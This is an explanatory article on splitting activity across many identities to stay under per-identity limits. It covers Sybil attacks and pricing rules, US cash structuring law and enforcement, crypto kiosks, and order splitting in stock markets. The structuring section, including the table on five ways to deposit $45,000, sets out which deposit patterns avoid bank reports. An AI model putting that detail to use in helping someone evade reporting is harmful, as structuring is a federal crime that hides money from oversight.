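# Splitting activity across identities to stay under per-entity caps

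## Why a limit on each identity does not limit the total

Many rules limit how much one person, account, address or device may do. A box office sells each customer a few tickets, an online service accepts a fixed number of requests a day from each account, and a bank must report any cash deposit above a set sum. One actor can get past such a limit by using several identities and keeping each of them under it. Banking law calls this "structuring", economists write about false names, and computer scientists use the term "Sybil attack" when one actor poses as many independent participants in a system.

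The *principal* is the person or organisation for whose benefit one or more identities act. An *identity* is whatever the limit counts as one actor, such as a name, an account, an internet address, an access key or a running copy of an AI agent. A *per-identity cap* limits how much one identity may do, hold or buy, usually within a set period. That amount is the identity's *allowance*. *Splitting* means dividing one principal's activity among several identities or transactions so that each stays under the limit.

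Operators want to limit principals but can usually count only identities. In *Flow Rate Fairness*, the network engineer Briscoe attacked a rule of this kind on the internet, where routers share capacity equally among data transfers, however many each user has opened. He compared it to calling food rations fair because all the boxes are the same size, regardless of how many boxes each person collects.

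### What the limit does and what it is for

A cap stops the activity, a reporting threshold lets it continue but puts it on record, and a tiered charge lets it continue at a higher price. Many water utilities use a tiered charge called an increasing block tariff, under which each further block of water costs more per unit than the last. *Counteracting Inequality in Markets via Convex Pricing* (Goel and Plaut, 2020) lists Israel, South Africa, Spain, Jordan and the United States among the countries with such tariffs. By splitting, a principal gains more activity under a cap, privacy under a reporting threshold, and a lower bill under a tiered charge.

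Some caps are meant to limit a total, such as the load on a server. Each extra identity adds to that total, and the operator or the public bears the harm. Other caps are meant to divide a stock that is already finite. Splitting activity across identities then leaves the total unchanged but moves part of it from one claimant to another.

de Frutos (1999), in *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem*, gives an example with figures. Creditors claim 100, 200, 300 and 400 from an estate worth 400. The rule pays each of them half the claim or a common ceiling, whichever is less. The ceiling that uses up the estate is 125, so the creditors receive 50, 100, 125 and 125. Now the largest creditor presents the claim of 400 as two claims of 200 under two names. The ceiling drops to 87.5 and the two names together collect 175. The additional 50 comes from the creditor with a claim of 200, who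 loses 12.5, and the creditor with a claim of 300, who loses 37.5. Both now have a reason to split as well.

### The arithmetic of a cap

If each of *N* identities may do up to *c*, together they may do up to *N* × *c*. The total is therefore limited only if *N* is, and the cap does not limit *N*. Even if every customer has only one account, a service that caps each account at 100 requests and grows from 1,000 to 5,000 customers raises its permitted total from 100,000 to 500,000 requests.

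Under a cap of *c* per identity, a principal who wants to do an amount *A* needs *A*/*c* identities, rounded up. Halving the cap roughly doubles the number of identities needed, but the principal can still do *A*.

Whether the principal goes to the trouble is a matter of cost. Suppose that one unit of activity is worth *v*, that one more identity costs *k* in money and effort, and that it carries an expected penalty *q*, meaning the chance that the operator finds it multiplied by what the principal then loses. An additional identity that uses its whole allowance brings in *v* × *c*. Splitting pays when

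*v* × *c* > *k* + *q*.

In a made-up example, an online service caps each account at 100 units a month, and each unit is worth 50 cents to the principal, so a full allowance is worth 50 dollars. Each extra account costs 8 dollars to open. Every month the operator finds 2 per cent of extra accounts and fines the owner 500 dollars for each, an expected penalty of 10 dollars per extra account. The principal therefore gains 50 − 18 = 32 dollars on each extra account in its first month. Doing 1,000 units takes ten accounts, and the nine extra ones gain the principal 288 dollars. If the principal wanted 1,020 units, an eleventh account would not be worth opening, because its 20 units would be worth only 10 dollars, less than the 18 dollars in expected costs.

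The same inequality gives the cap at which splitting is no longer worthwhile, (*k* + *q*)/*v*, here 36 units. An operator could therefore end the splitting by cutting the cap to 35. But that would leave every customer with a single account about a third of the old allowance, so operators more often try to raise *k* or *q*.

Neither of them is really constant. Suppose that when the operator finds one of the nine surplus accounts, it can trace the other eight. The chance of losing each account then rises from 2 per cent to about 17, and the expected penalty rises to about 83 dollars, which is more than the allowance is worth.

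The cost per identity tends to fall as an operator adds more of them. In *Identity Amortization*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) study defences that demand a resource for each identity, such as a verified phone number, when one resource can serve several identities. If a number costs *K* and can verify *m* accounts, and each account needs *e* in other costs, then *g* accounts cost *K* × (*g*/*m*, rounded up) + *g* × *e*. With a 5-dollar number that verifies five accounts and 1 dollar of other costs for each account, ten accounts cost 20 dollars, whereas buying a separate number for each would cost 60. Using published prices for phone verification, Maleki and colleagues calculate that estimates made account by account overstate the cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

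Some goals bring no gain until a principal controls enough identities. For example, a principal who wants to outvote everyone else gains nothing until they have the last vote they need. *Quantifying resistance to the Sybil attack*, by Margolin and Levine, finds such an attack worthwhile only when the ratio of the whole goal's value to the cost of identities exceeds a critical value, which varies by application.

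### The shape of the charge

A cap is one member of a larger family of rules. Let a rule impose a charge *f*(*x*) on an identity that does an amount *x*. A principal who spreads *x* evenly over *n* identities pays

*n* × *f*(*x*/*n*) + *n* × *k*,

with any expected penalty now counted inside *k*. Everything depends on how *f* grows. The table compares four rules for a principal who wants 100 units and pays 5 for each identity. The first three charge exactly 100 for the whole amount under a single name.

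| Rule | Charge, one name | Charge, four names | With identity costs, one name | With identity costs, four names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising rate, *x*²/100 | 100 | 25 | 105 | 45 |
| Proportional, *x* | 100 | 100 | 105 | 120 |
| Volume discount, 10√*x* | 100 | 200 | 105 | 220 |
| Cap of 25 units, no charge below it | not allowed | 0 | not allowed | 20 |

Splitting activity across identities lowers the total charge when the charge rises faster than the activity. Under a proportional charge, splitting saves nothing, and the principal still pays for the extra identities. When the charge per unit falls with volume, splitting raises the total charge. A cap is an extreme case of a charge that rises faster than activity, since the charge is zero up to the limit *c* and infinite beyond it.

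When the rate rises with activity, splitting the activity equally across names costs the least. If one name has 30 units and another has 20, the 30th unit under the first costs more than a 21st would under the second, so moving units to the second saves money until both have 25. In the table's first row, four and five names cost the same, 45, and adding a sixth would cost more than it saved.

A reporting threshold fits this scheme less well because its burden applies all at once at the threshold. Only pieces below the threshold avoid a report. Splitting a deposit of three times the threshold into two equal parts produces two reports instead of one.

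The same break-even test applies to a tiered charge, with the gap between prices replacing *v*. If the first 10 units cost 1 dollar each and the rest cost 3 dollars each, 20 units cost 40 dollars under one name and 20 dollars under two. The second name saves 2 dollars on each of 10 units, so it is worth having if it costs less than 20 dollars.

Volume discounts reverse the incentive, so buyers want to merge and present themselves as one large customer. But as Alger (1999) shows in *Consumer strategies limiting the monopolist's power*, when a seller offers only fixed packages, a discount on the large one does not always stop people from buying several small ones, since two small packages may hold an amount closer to what the buyer wants. The table treats the total as fixed, but these buyers can change it.

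The charge can be waiting time instead of money. Moulin (2008), in *Proportional scheduling, split-proofness, and merge-proofness*, points out that a user can shorten the wait by splitting one job into several when a queue serves the shortest jobs first, or by merging jobs when it serves the longest first.

De Frutos proves that, for dividing an estate, only a proportional rule is proof against both splitting and merging. But proportional rules give up the protection for small users that caps and rising tariffs are meant to provide. Goel and Plaut observe that under a single price per unit, the buyer who values a good most may buy all of it. A rising tariff protects small users by charging less for the first units, but a principal with many identities can buy every unit at that lower price.

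In Goel and Plaut's main case, a buyer's benefit is proportional to the quantity, so each additional false name yields the same surplus as the one before. A rational buyer therefore creates either no false names or an unlimited number of them. A planner who knows roughly what a name costs can limit how steep the tariff is so that the surplus per name stays below that cost.

They also prove that no cleverer tariff solves the problem in general. Suppose one keen buyer values each unit at *w* dollars, with *w* above 1, and everyone else values it at 1 dollar. The others will pay at most *x* dollars for *x* units. The keen buyer can buy the same bundle under a new name for that price plus *k* dollars, the cost of the name, and will keep doing so as long as *w* × *x* exceeds *x* + *k*. When the market settles, none of the others can hold more than *k*/(*w* − 1) units. If the keen buyer values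 the good at twice what the others do and a name costs 10 cents, each of the others ends up with at most a tenth of a unit, whatever the tariff.

### Splitting over time and splitting over names

Most caps apply per period, so a principal can spread activity over time as well as across identities. Over *T* periods, a cap of *c* per period allows one identity *c* × *T* and *N* identities *N* × *c* × *T*. Briscoe describes both loopholes in the equal sharing of internet capacity, where a user gains by opening more transfers than others and by keeping them going for longer.

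A principal can get around a daily cap under one name without deception, by waiting, because the cap limits the rate but not the total. It can even fail to limit the rate, since an identity that uses its whole allowance just before midnight and again just after has done twice the cap within minutes. The operator can fix both problems from its own records, by lengthening the period or keeping a running total for the name. Briscoe gives the example of a refugee camp where helpers divide each loaf equally among whoever is in the queue, and one person joins every queue. The helpers could catch this only with a record of earlier queues, which is easy to keep as long as the person uses one name. Splitting activity across names makes such a record ineffective, because the history the operator needs is scattered across identities that appear unrelated.

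The monthly cost of an identity also falls the longer it is kept. The 8-dollar account in the example above costs 67 cents a month if a principal keeps it for a year. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Identity Creation*, therefore argue that defences should require resources to maintain an identity as well as to create it. A defence passes their test if keeping *s* identities active for *T* periods takes at least *sT*/*A* times the resources an honest participant spends on one identity in one period, where *A* is the attacker's efficiency advantage. They put *A* between a thousand and ten million for puzzles that fast hardware can solve in bulk, but at 2 to 8 on ordinary processors for a calculation that a machine must carry out step by step, separately for each identity and against a common deadline.

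### Three ways to get more identities

A principal can create more identities. If a service asks only for an email address, this takes a few minutes. If it sends a code to a phone, the principal can pay to use a number. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduces an index of the daily price of such verifications for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries, and Min (2025), in *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds*, reports prices as low as 8 cents. These prices change, and *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) treats the cost of an identity as set by supply and demand, so a rush to split activity may make identities more expensive.

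A principal can also borrow or buy identities from real people, such as relatives, employees or strangers who rent out an account. These identities pass any check that they belong to real people. The principal pays whatever the lender asks and risks the lender keeping the goods or revealing the arrangement.

The principal can also spread the activity over several providers, each with its own cap. This may not require a false name, and each provider, looking only at its own records, finds a customer within the limit.

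### Three kinds of remedy

An operator can make identities scarce by requiring a document, deposit or device for each. This raises *k* and, if the check is good enough, bounds *N*. Someone has to do the checking, because the computer scientist John Douceur showed that a system without a central authority cannot in general stop one actor from posing as many. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) shows that tying influence to a scarce resource does not by itself stop an actor from gathering influence at less than proportional cost, whether by copying identities, delegation or pooling.

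An *aggregation rule* adds up the activity of all identities under common ownership or control and compares the sum with the limit. The principal's charge becomes *f*(*x*) however many identities the principal uses, and the ten accounts in the example have 100 units between them. It is hard to find out which identities belong together, and charging more for each additional identity does not avoid this problem. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026), a study of voting in organisations whose members hold digital tokens, notes that an escalating fee on wallets works only if the organisation knows which wallets share an owner.

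Finally, the operator can limit the total, or the effect that the cap was meant to control indirectly. A server that refuses every request beyond its capacity is safe from overload however many accounts send requests, though someone who splits activity across accounts may leave too little capacity for honest users. Briscoe's proposal for the internet targets the effect by holding users accountable for the congestion they cause. He measures congestion as the rate at which a user sends data multiplied by the share of data the network drops, added up over time. A user who sends 300 kilobits a second for half a second, while the network drops a tenth of the traffic, causes 15 kilobits of congestion. Splitting that traffic into ten transfers of 30 kilobits a second over the same half second causes the same total congestion.

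## Cash deposits kept below the bank reporting threshold

Anyone in the United States may deposit any amount of cash, but if the total passes $10,000 in one business day, the bank must file a *currency transaction report* with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. This requirement comes from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and a 1972 Treasury regulation that set the $10,000 threshold. It also covers withdrawals, and it applies to casinos and *money services businesses* such as cheque cashers and currency exchangers. A report does not imply wrongdoing. Criminals who would have to explain their cash benefit most from the privacy of staying below the threshold, but many people with lawful money want that privacy too.

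### What the bank adds up

The form records the *conductor*, who hands over or receives the cash, and the *beneficiary*, for whom the conductor acts. If a bookkeeper deposits $15,000 of a restaurant's takings in its account, the bookkeeper is the conductor and the restaurant the beneficiary. The bank checks the bookkeeper's identity, collects details of both and files the form electronically.

In 1987 the Treasury added an aggregation rule to catch people who split their cash transactions. The Government Accountability Office describes the rule in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). A bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank totals cash in and cash out separately, so a customer who deposits $6,000 and withdraws $6,000 on the same day triggers no report. Transactions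 at different branches and cash machines of the same bank count together.

The bank has to total cash deposits both by the person who makes them and by the person or business that receives them. If a courier deposits $6,000 into one shop's account and $6,000 into another's, the bank must report the courier's $12,000 total. If three employees each deposit $4,000 into their employer's account, the bank must report the $12,000 the employer received.

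Cash deposits can still avoid the reporting rule. The count restarts each business day, so $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday are not added together. Each bank counts only its own transactions, so $9,000 deposited at each of two banks on the same day is not combined either. If several people bring in the cash, the bank can combine their deposits only if it knows they are acting for the same person.

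### An offence that depends on purpose

Congress made splitting deposits to avoid bank reports a crime in October 1986. Section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code prohibits anyone acting "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements from causing a bank to omit a report or file a false or incomplete one. It also prohibits structuring a transaction for that purpose, attempting to do so, or helping someone else do so. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender breaks another federal law at the same time or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months.

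*Appendix G* of the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC) manual for bank examiners quotes the regulation that defines structuring. The definition covers transactions "in any amount, at one or more financial institutions, on one or more days", whether a person acts alone, with others or on behalf of others. It therefore includes cash that the aggregation rule misses because the owner spread it over days, banks or depositors.

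The offence has no minimum amount or time window, so it depends only on the reason for the deposits. A shopkeeper who deposits daily takings of about $9,000 commits no crime, but someone who splits $45,000 in cash into daily deposits of $9,000 to avoid a report does, although their bank statements may look the same. Prosecutors have to show that the defendant knew about the reporting rule and acted to avoid it. Officials at Homeland Security Investigations told GAO that a higher threshold would make a suspect's knowledge of it harder to prove.

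In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court decided whether a defendant had to know that splitting was illegal. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Reno casino $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. When an official told him that the casino would have to report the payment, he went to nearby banks in a limousine the casino had provided and bought cashier's cheques, each for less than $10,000 and each from a different bank. A jury convicted him of structuring.

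The penalty clause at the time applied to people who broke the law "willfully". By five votes to four, the Court read this to mean that prosecutors had to prove Ratzlaf knew his conduct was unlawful, not just that he knew of the banks' duty to report and meant to get around it.

Congress undid the ruling in September of the same year by giving section 5324 its own penalty clause, which covers "whoever violates this section" and omits the word "willfully". Since then, not knowing that it was a crime has been no defence for someone who knew about the reports and split cash to avoid them. Many bank and credit union representatives told GAO that some customers who are uneasy about giving personal details cancel a large transaction or break it into smaller ones. Those who split a transaction to avoid the report may be committing a federal offence.

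### The suspicious activity report

Because the offence depends on purpose, someone has to notice the pattern of deposits, and the government gives this task to banks. In 1992 Congress authorised the Treasury to require *suspicious activity reports*, which banks file when they suspect a crime. FinCEN's ruling *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005) explains that a bank must file one for split deposits if the transactions involve or add up to at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they are designed to evade the Bank Secrecy Act. Deposits made on different business days are not added together for a currency transaction report, but they can be for a suspicious activity report.

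A bank can automate currency transaction reports because they require only totals and names. For a suspicious activity report, it must also judge the customer's motive. FinCEN declined to set a fixed number of days or dollars to monitor, and told banks to match their monitoring to their own products, locations and customers. Under the examiners' manual, a bank that sees a customer deposit $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday should review the account's history and the nature of the transactions before concluding that the customer is structuring.

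Sometimes people split cash before it reaches the bank by using it to buy money orders at many places and depositing them later. According to the FFIEC, typical signs are consecutive serial numbers, matching handwriting, and groups of money orders that total just under $10,000 or $3,000. Banks must record cash purchases of money orders of $3,000 or more, so a buyer who stays below that amount can also avoid showing identification.

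### $45,000 paid in five ways

A bank must report only cash deposits above $10,000, so someone with $45,000 in cash needs at least five deposits to avoid a report. The table assumes deposits of $9,000 each.

| How the cash arrives | Currency transaction report | Suspicious activity report | Structuring offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One deposit of $45,000 | Yes | Not because of the size alone | No |
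| Five branches of one bank, same day | Yes, for $45,000, once the bank links the deposits | Likely | If the purpose was to avoid a report, even though the plan failed |
| One bank, five business days | No | If the bank suspects the purpose | If the purpose was to avoid a report |
| Five banks, same day | No | Possible, but each bank sees one deposit | If the purpose was to avoid a report |
| Five friends, each into their own account at one bank, same day, to pass on later | Only if the bank knows that they act for one person | If the bank sees the connection | If the purpose was to avoid a report, for the owner and for friends who share it |

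If the friends had paid the cash into the owner's account, the owner's total would have been $45,000 and the bank would have had to report it. Depositing it in their own accounts hides the owner.

The owner who goes to five branches gets the worst result, because the bank reports the full amount anyway and may also file a suspicious activity report describing the customer's behaviour. A single deposit would have led only to a routine form, one of about 21 million filed that year.

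When the owner makes all the deposits in person, splitting needs no extra identity, and each additional $9,000 requires only another trip. The cost of an identity in the break-even inequality is then close to zero, so only the expected penalty deters splitting. The expected penalty is lowest when the cash goes to five banks, because no single bank sees a pattern.

### How aggregation works in practice

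GAO's review shows how much trouble the same-day rule causes, even in simpler cases. GAO analysed FinCEN's data on currency transaction reports filed in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. It also surveyed all 327 federal, state and local law enforcement agencies with direct access to the reports, and weighted the 197 responses to represent all 327. Its interviews with 13 banks and credit unions and 11 industry groups describe the problems filers face but cannot show how common those problems are.

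The main complaint was about totaling cash transactions by conductor, the person who carries them out. Someone who pays $4,000 into another person's account in the morning may not be a customer of the bank, and the teller cannot know whether they will return with $7,000 in the afternoon. If the teller takes no name, the bank cannot link the two deposits later. Some banks therefore record the conductor of every cash transaction, and one large bank does so starting at $500. Three large banks read the rules differently and collect no information about the conductors of transactions below $10,000.

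Under FinCEN's guidance, a bank may tick a box marked "aggregate transactions" and leave the people who made the transactions unnamed if it identified none of them, each transaction was below $10,000, and at least one went through a teller. A person who deposits cash into several accounts therefore has a better chance of going unnoticed at some banks than at others.

Casinos have a harder time than banks tracking a customer's total cash transactions, because many of their guests have no account there. Gaming industry representatives told GAO that staff sometimes follow players on surveillance cameras to add up their cash. Reviewing and adding up a single day's transactions usually takes 7 to 12 hours, and up to two days in busy periods.

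More than half of the state and local agencies that GAO interviewed, and officials from some federal agencies, found large aggregated reports hard to review and not necessarily useful. One large bank described reports with more than 750 parties, which it splits up by region. Other interviewees complained that such reports can combine unrelated transactions, which makes it impossible to follow the money.

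In fiscal year 2023, law enforcement accessed 52.4 per cent of the reports on file with more than 50 parties, compared with 2.3 per cent of all reports. But a report with 750 names matches many more searches than a report with one, and GAO does not take the high figure as a sign of usefulness.

Representatives of two banks proposed adding up cash deposits by beneficiary only. This would make the rule much simpler to apply, but it would also let one courier pay $9,000 into each of ten people's accounts at the same bank on the same day without a report. GAO recommended that FinCEN simplify and clarify the aggregation requirements but did not say which part to drop. FinCEN agreed.

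### How many reports there are, and how much splitting

Financial institutions filed 20.9 million currency transaction reports in fiscal year 2023, up from 12.9 million in 2002. They filed about 167 million over the ten years that GAO studied, and law enforcement agencies opened 5.4 per cent of these through FinCEN's portal. In 2023, the agencies opened less than 3 per cent, even counting those they opened through their internal systems.

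Opening a report is an imperfect measure of use, because an investigator can download 5,000 at a time and read none of them, or see the main fields in search results without opening any. The survey results were more favourable. An estimated 96 per cent of agencies had used the reports since January 2021, and 91 per cent called them important to investigations or prosecutions. But 90 per cent said they could have used suspicious activity reports on matters other than structuring instead, and 64 per cent of all agencies said they could have done so with similar efficiency.

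The threshold can also be useful when criminals avoid triggering a report. Officials at most of the agencies that GAO interviewed said that criminals know about the rule and change their behaviour to avoid it. Many of these officials added that this change exposes the criminals in other ways, above all through suspicious activity reports about structuring. If so, a low share of opened reports does not prove the threshold useless, because it also makes people with criminal cash take extra steps that a bank may notice.

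In each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023, financial institutions recorded more than 900,000 instances of structuring on suspicious activity reports. From 2019 to 2022, law enforcement accessed these reports through the portal more than 450,000 times a year. The access counts may include repeat views, so they do not give the share of reports that anyone read.

Convictions are far rarer. The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a research centre at Syracuse University, listed four under section 5324 for fiscal year 2026 as of late July, with about two months of the year left, on its page *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. The page doesn't explain how TRAC counts convictions. If TRAC classes each case by its main charge, the figure leaves out people convicted of structuring along with drug dealing or fraud, but even a much larger number would be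 far below the 900,000.

These figures do not measure how much structuring takes place. A suspicious activity report records a bank's suspicion, which may be wrong, and deposits that no bank suspected are not counted. A rise in reports may be due to more splitting, better detection software or more cautious compliance departments. The data also cannot show how many people the offence deters, because someone who decides to make one large deposit looks like any other customer.

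If there were many more cash deposits between $9,000 and $10,000 than between $8,000 and $9,000, the excess would be a rough estimate of splitting. But FinCEN does not normally receive this information, because banks do not report ordinary cash deposits below the threshold. GAO's calculations cover only amounts above it. Had the threshold been $20,000 in fiscal year 2023, financial institutions would have filed 65 per cent fewer reports, so most of the amounts they reported were between $10,000 and $20,000.

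### Cash machines that sell cryptocurrency

The same methods work at cryptocurrency kiosks, which look like cash machines and have no teller to become suspicious. The customer gives some identification, enters a digital wallet address and feeds in banknotes, and the machine sends cryptocurrency to that address. FinCEN (2025), in an August notice, cites operators' own listings showing 37,342 such machines in the United States at the start of 2025, up from 4,128 six years earlier. The operators are money services businesses, so they must file currency transaction reports, as well as suspicious activity reports for transactions starting at $2,000.

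Some kiosks require only a phone number, so a customer with several numbers may look like several people, and the operator's totals for that customer will be too low. Operators can also deliberately ignore suspicious transactions. FinCEN describes the case of Kais Mohammad, a former bank employee who had trained others in compliance and ran a business called Herocoin from 2014 to 2019. His machines required no identification and let customers make repeated transactions of up to $3,000 each, and he never reported any as suspicious. Herocoin exchanged up to $25 million, some of it for criminals, and in 2021 a federal court sentenced Mohammad to two years in prison.

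FinCEN also reports that some operators have helped customers structure transactions, and cites a 2021 finding that more than a third of the companies running kiosks in New Jersey had not registered. An aggregation rule does little when the business responsible for totaling the transactions profits from not doing so.

The law firm Burgher Gray summarises the warning signs for virtual currency kiosks in *FinCEN Raises Red Flags on CVC Kiosks* (2025). One is a customer who makes several deposits just below $2,000 or $10,000 at different machines or locations. Another is a group of customers in different places who pay into the same wallet. To detect the second, the operator totals deposits by wallet, much as a bank totals them by beneficiary. A principal can create new wallets for free, so this sign will mostly catch careless principals.

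People depositing cash may not know whom they are helping. Fraudsters often tell victims to pay at a cryptocurrency kiosk, and in 2024 the FBI's complaint centre received more than 10,956 complaints involving kiosks, with reported losses of about $246.7 million. Several strangers paying into one wallet may all be victims of the same fraudster, who is in effect using their identities. According to law enforcement, fraudsters have sent victims to particular kiosks, sometimes in another state, probably to avoid operators with strong controls.

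California went beyond reporting and barred operators from taking more than $1,000 a day from a customer or paying out more than $1,000 a day to one. But each operator can only track customers at its own machines, so a person who visits three operators can still deposit $3,000 in a day.

### Has the threshold changed?

In September 2026 the general threshold still applied to amounts over $10,000. On 15 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that his department was working on increases. He wants to combine higher thresholds with credit for banks that have known a customer for a long time, PYMNTS reported in *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*. In July, FinCEN's director had said that officials might raise the threshold, though a related proposal for new rules did not include an increase, according to Roland (2026) in *US FinCEN chief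 pressed by lawmakers of both parties*. A House committee has sent the *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026) to the full House. The bill would raise the threshold to $30,000, according to a summary by its sponsor, Rep. Loudermilk.

Inflation is the main argument for raising the threshold. GAO calculates that $10,000 in 1972 was worth about $72,880 in 2023, and that a threshold adjusted for inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90 per cent in every year since 2014. But an estimated 76 per cent of law enforcement agencies thought a higher threshold would harm their ability to fight crime. A higher threshold would make splitting easier, since at $30,000 someone with $45,000 would need two deposits instead of five, but far fewer people would have a reason to split their deposits.

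FinCEN can lower the cash reporting threshold in named areas by issuing a temporary rule called a *geographic targeting order*. In March 2025 it used one to require money services businesses in some counties on the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200, and in September 2025 it raised the threshold to $1,000, according to the law firm Orrick's *FinCEN updates its money reporting requirement min. from $200 to $1K* (2025). In July 2026 a divided federal appeals court upheld a preliminary injunction against the $200 rule, according to Financial Services Perspectives (2026).

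FinCEN's latest geographic targeting order for money services businesses took effect on 3 September 2026 and runs until 1 March 2027. It covers cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000 in parts of Texas and New Mexico (The National Law Review, *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses*, 2026). Keeping $45,000 out of these reports would take 46 transactions, each below $1,000. FinCEN is encouraging businesses to file voluntary suspicious activity reports when they see such splitting. Section 5324 also covers evasion of these orders. The reports might also show whether cash transactions at these businesses cluster just below $10,000, which the ordinary reporting system cannot show.

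### Seizures from people with lawful money

The offence depends on the depositor's purpose, not on the source of the money, so a person can commit it with honest earnings. The government could also seize money before proving that purpose in court. Civil forfeiture allows it to take property it links to an offence without first convicting the owner, and for years criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used this power against bank accounts with a pattern of deposits below $10,000.

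The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) reviewed a sample of these cases from fiscal years 2012 to 2015 in *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017). TIGTA found that the money came from a legal source in 91 per cent of the 278 investigations where the source could be determined, according to *Treasury Inspector General* (2017) from the Institute for Justice, which campaigns and litigates against civil forfeiture. In 231 cases the money was lawful and there was no sign of a tax offence, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Watchdog* (2017). The government kept $17.3 million from those cases, an average of about $75,000 each.

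These figures show whose money the IRS seized in the cases it investigated. Because investigators chose which cases to pursue, the figures do not mean that nine in ten people who structure deposits are honest. The owners may also still have split their deposits on purpose. According to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*, investigators mainly went after law-abiding people and businesses because they were easier targets. They were probably easier because a shop's takings sit in an account under the owner's real name, while a money launderer tends to move cash on quickly.

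The National Law Review's *Taxpayer Advocate Questions IRS CID’s Narrow Reading* reports that TIGTA also found 21 cases in which investigators had compromised people's rights. The inspector general made nine recommendations, and the IRS investigators' response was mixed, according to Money Laundering News (2017).

The IRS had already said in October 2014 that it would no longer seize lawful money over structuring alone unless there were exceptional circumstances and a senior official approved. Investigators continued to mishandle some cases after the change, according to ABA Banking Journal.

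Since the Taxpayer First Act of 2019, the IRS may seize property over structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner split it to hide some other crime. The IRS must try to notify the owners within 30 days. If an owner asks for a hearing in time, the IRS must return the property unless a court finds probable cause, normally within another 30 days. These limits apply only to seizures by the IRS. The Act did not change the offence, so a shopkeeper who keeps deposits of honest takings below $10,000 a day to avoid the paperwork can still go to prison.

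## Order splitting and position limits in financial markets

Fund managers routinely split large share purchases into smaller orders to hide their size from other traders and get a better price. Unlike splitting cash deposits to avoid a bank report, which is a crime, this evades no rule, because stock exchanges set no general limit on how much one investor may buy in a day. Other financial markets do limit each person, for example to a maximum share of a government auction or a maximum number of futures contracts, and some traders have used other people's names to get past these limits.

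### Why traders cut up large orders

At any moment, the sellers on a stock exchange offer only a small number of shares near the current price. A buyer who ordered 400,000 shares at once would use up these offers and pay much more for the last shares than for the first. The buyer therefore sends many small orders over hours or days, which gives new sellers time to appear. Traders call the whole purchase a *metaorder* and the pieces *child orders*.

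The price still rises while the buyer works through the metaorder. This rise is called *price impact*, and on average it follows a square-root law:

*I* = *Y* × *σ* × √(*Q*/*V*)

Here *I* is the fractional price change from the start of the metaorder to its end. *Q* is the size of the metaorder, *V* is the number of shares the whole market trades in a day, and *σ* is the stock's volatility, roughly the size of its usual daily price move. *Y* is a constant between 0.5 and 1, according to *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (Maitrier, Loeper and Bouchaud, 2025).

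Suppose a share costs $50, the market trades 10 million shares a day and the volatility is 2 per cent. A metaorder for 400,000 shares is 4 per cent of the daily volume, and the square root of 0.04 is 0.2. With *Y* at 0.5, the impact equals 0.5 × 2 per cent × 0.2 = 0.2 per cent, or 10 cents a share. An order for 100,000 shares, a quarter of the size, would still move the price by 5 cents.

The price follows the same curve while the metaorder is under way, rising steeply at first and then more slowly, so the buyer pays, on average, two-thirds of the final rise on each share. For 400,000 shares that is about 6.7 cents each, or $26,700. The total cost grows with order size to the power 1.5, so an order four times as large costs eight times as much.

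The square-root impact formula has no term for the number of child orders or the time they take. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, compare two metaorders of the same size, one making up 0.1 per cent of trading while it lasts and the other 1 per cent. The first takes ten times as long but has essentially the same impact. Both the usual price move and the volume of trading are larger over a longer period, and these effects cancel out in the formula. Once the buyer has slowed down enough for new sellers to appear, further slicing does not reduce the impact.

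A long pause between orders may reduce the cost, because the price drifts back after the buyer stops, quickly at first and then over several days. If the impact of one order for 200,000 shares had faded completely before the next began, the two together would cost about $18,900 instead of $26,700. But the buyer would have to wait for days while the price typically moved by 2 per cent a day, or a dollar a share, for unrelated reasons.

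### How well the formula holds

The most complete test so far uses eight years of records from the Tokyo Stock Exchange, which identify the computer connection behind each order. One firm may have several connections, so Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, first grouped those belonging to the same trading desk. They then estimated the exponent, which should be 0.5 if the square-root law is right, for 2,299 stocks, counting a stock twice if it traded both before and after a change of system in 2015. The average was 0.489. Simulated data with a true exponent of 0.5 also gave 0.489, so the method slightly underestimates, and the corrected average is 0.500. Among 1,293 active traders, the average was 0.493. Estimates varied much more across traders than across stocks, mostly because there was less data on each trader.

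A much smaller test covers only Apple shares. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, had no information on who was trading, so he reconstructed 1,012 metaorders from runs of trades in the same direction. He estimates the exponent at 0.50, but the data are compatible with anything from 0.32 to 0.66. This range rules out impact proportional to size, which would require an exponent of 1. The reconstruction mixes in other people's trades, which probably inflates the estimate of *Y* by a factor of about two.

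The experiment by Maitrier and colleagues is more useful on the question of identities. They took anonymous public trade records and assigned each trade at random to one of a small number of invented traders, for example 4 or 40 in a test on European stock index futures. They counted consecutive trades in the same direction by the same invented trader as a metaorder. These metaorders obeyed the square-root law across a ten-thousandfold range of sizes. When the researchers flipped purchases and sales at random, the impact vanished, so the method alone does not produce the law. For some assets they had to tune the number of invented traders to get a realistic *Y*, but the law evidently does not depend on knowing who sent which trade.

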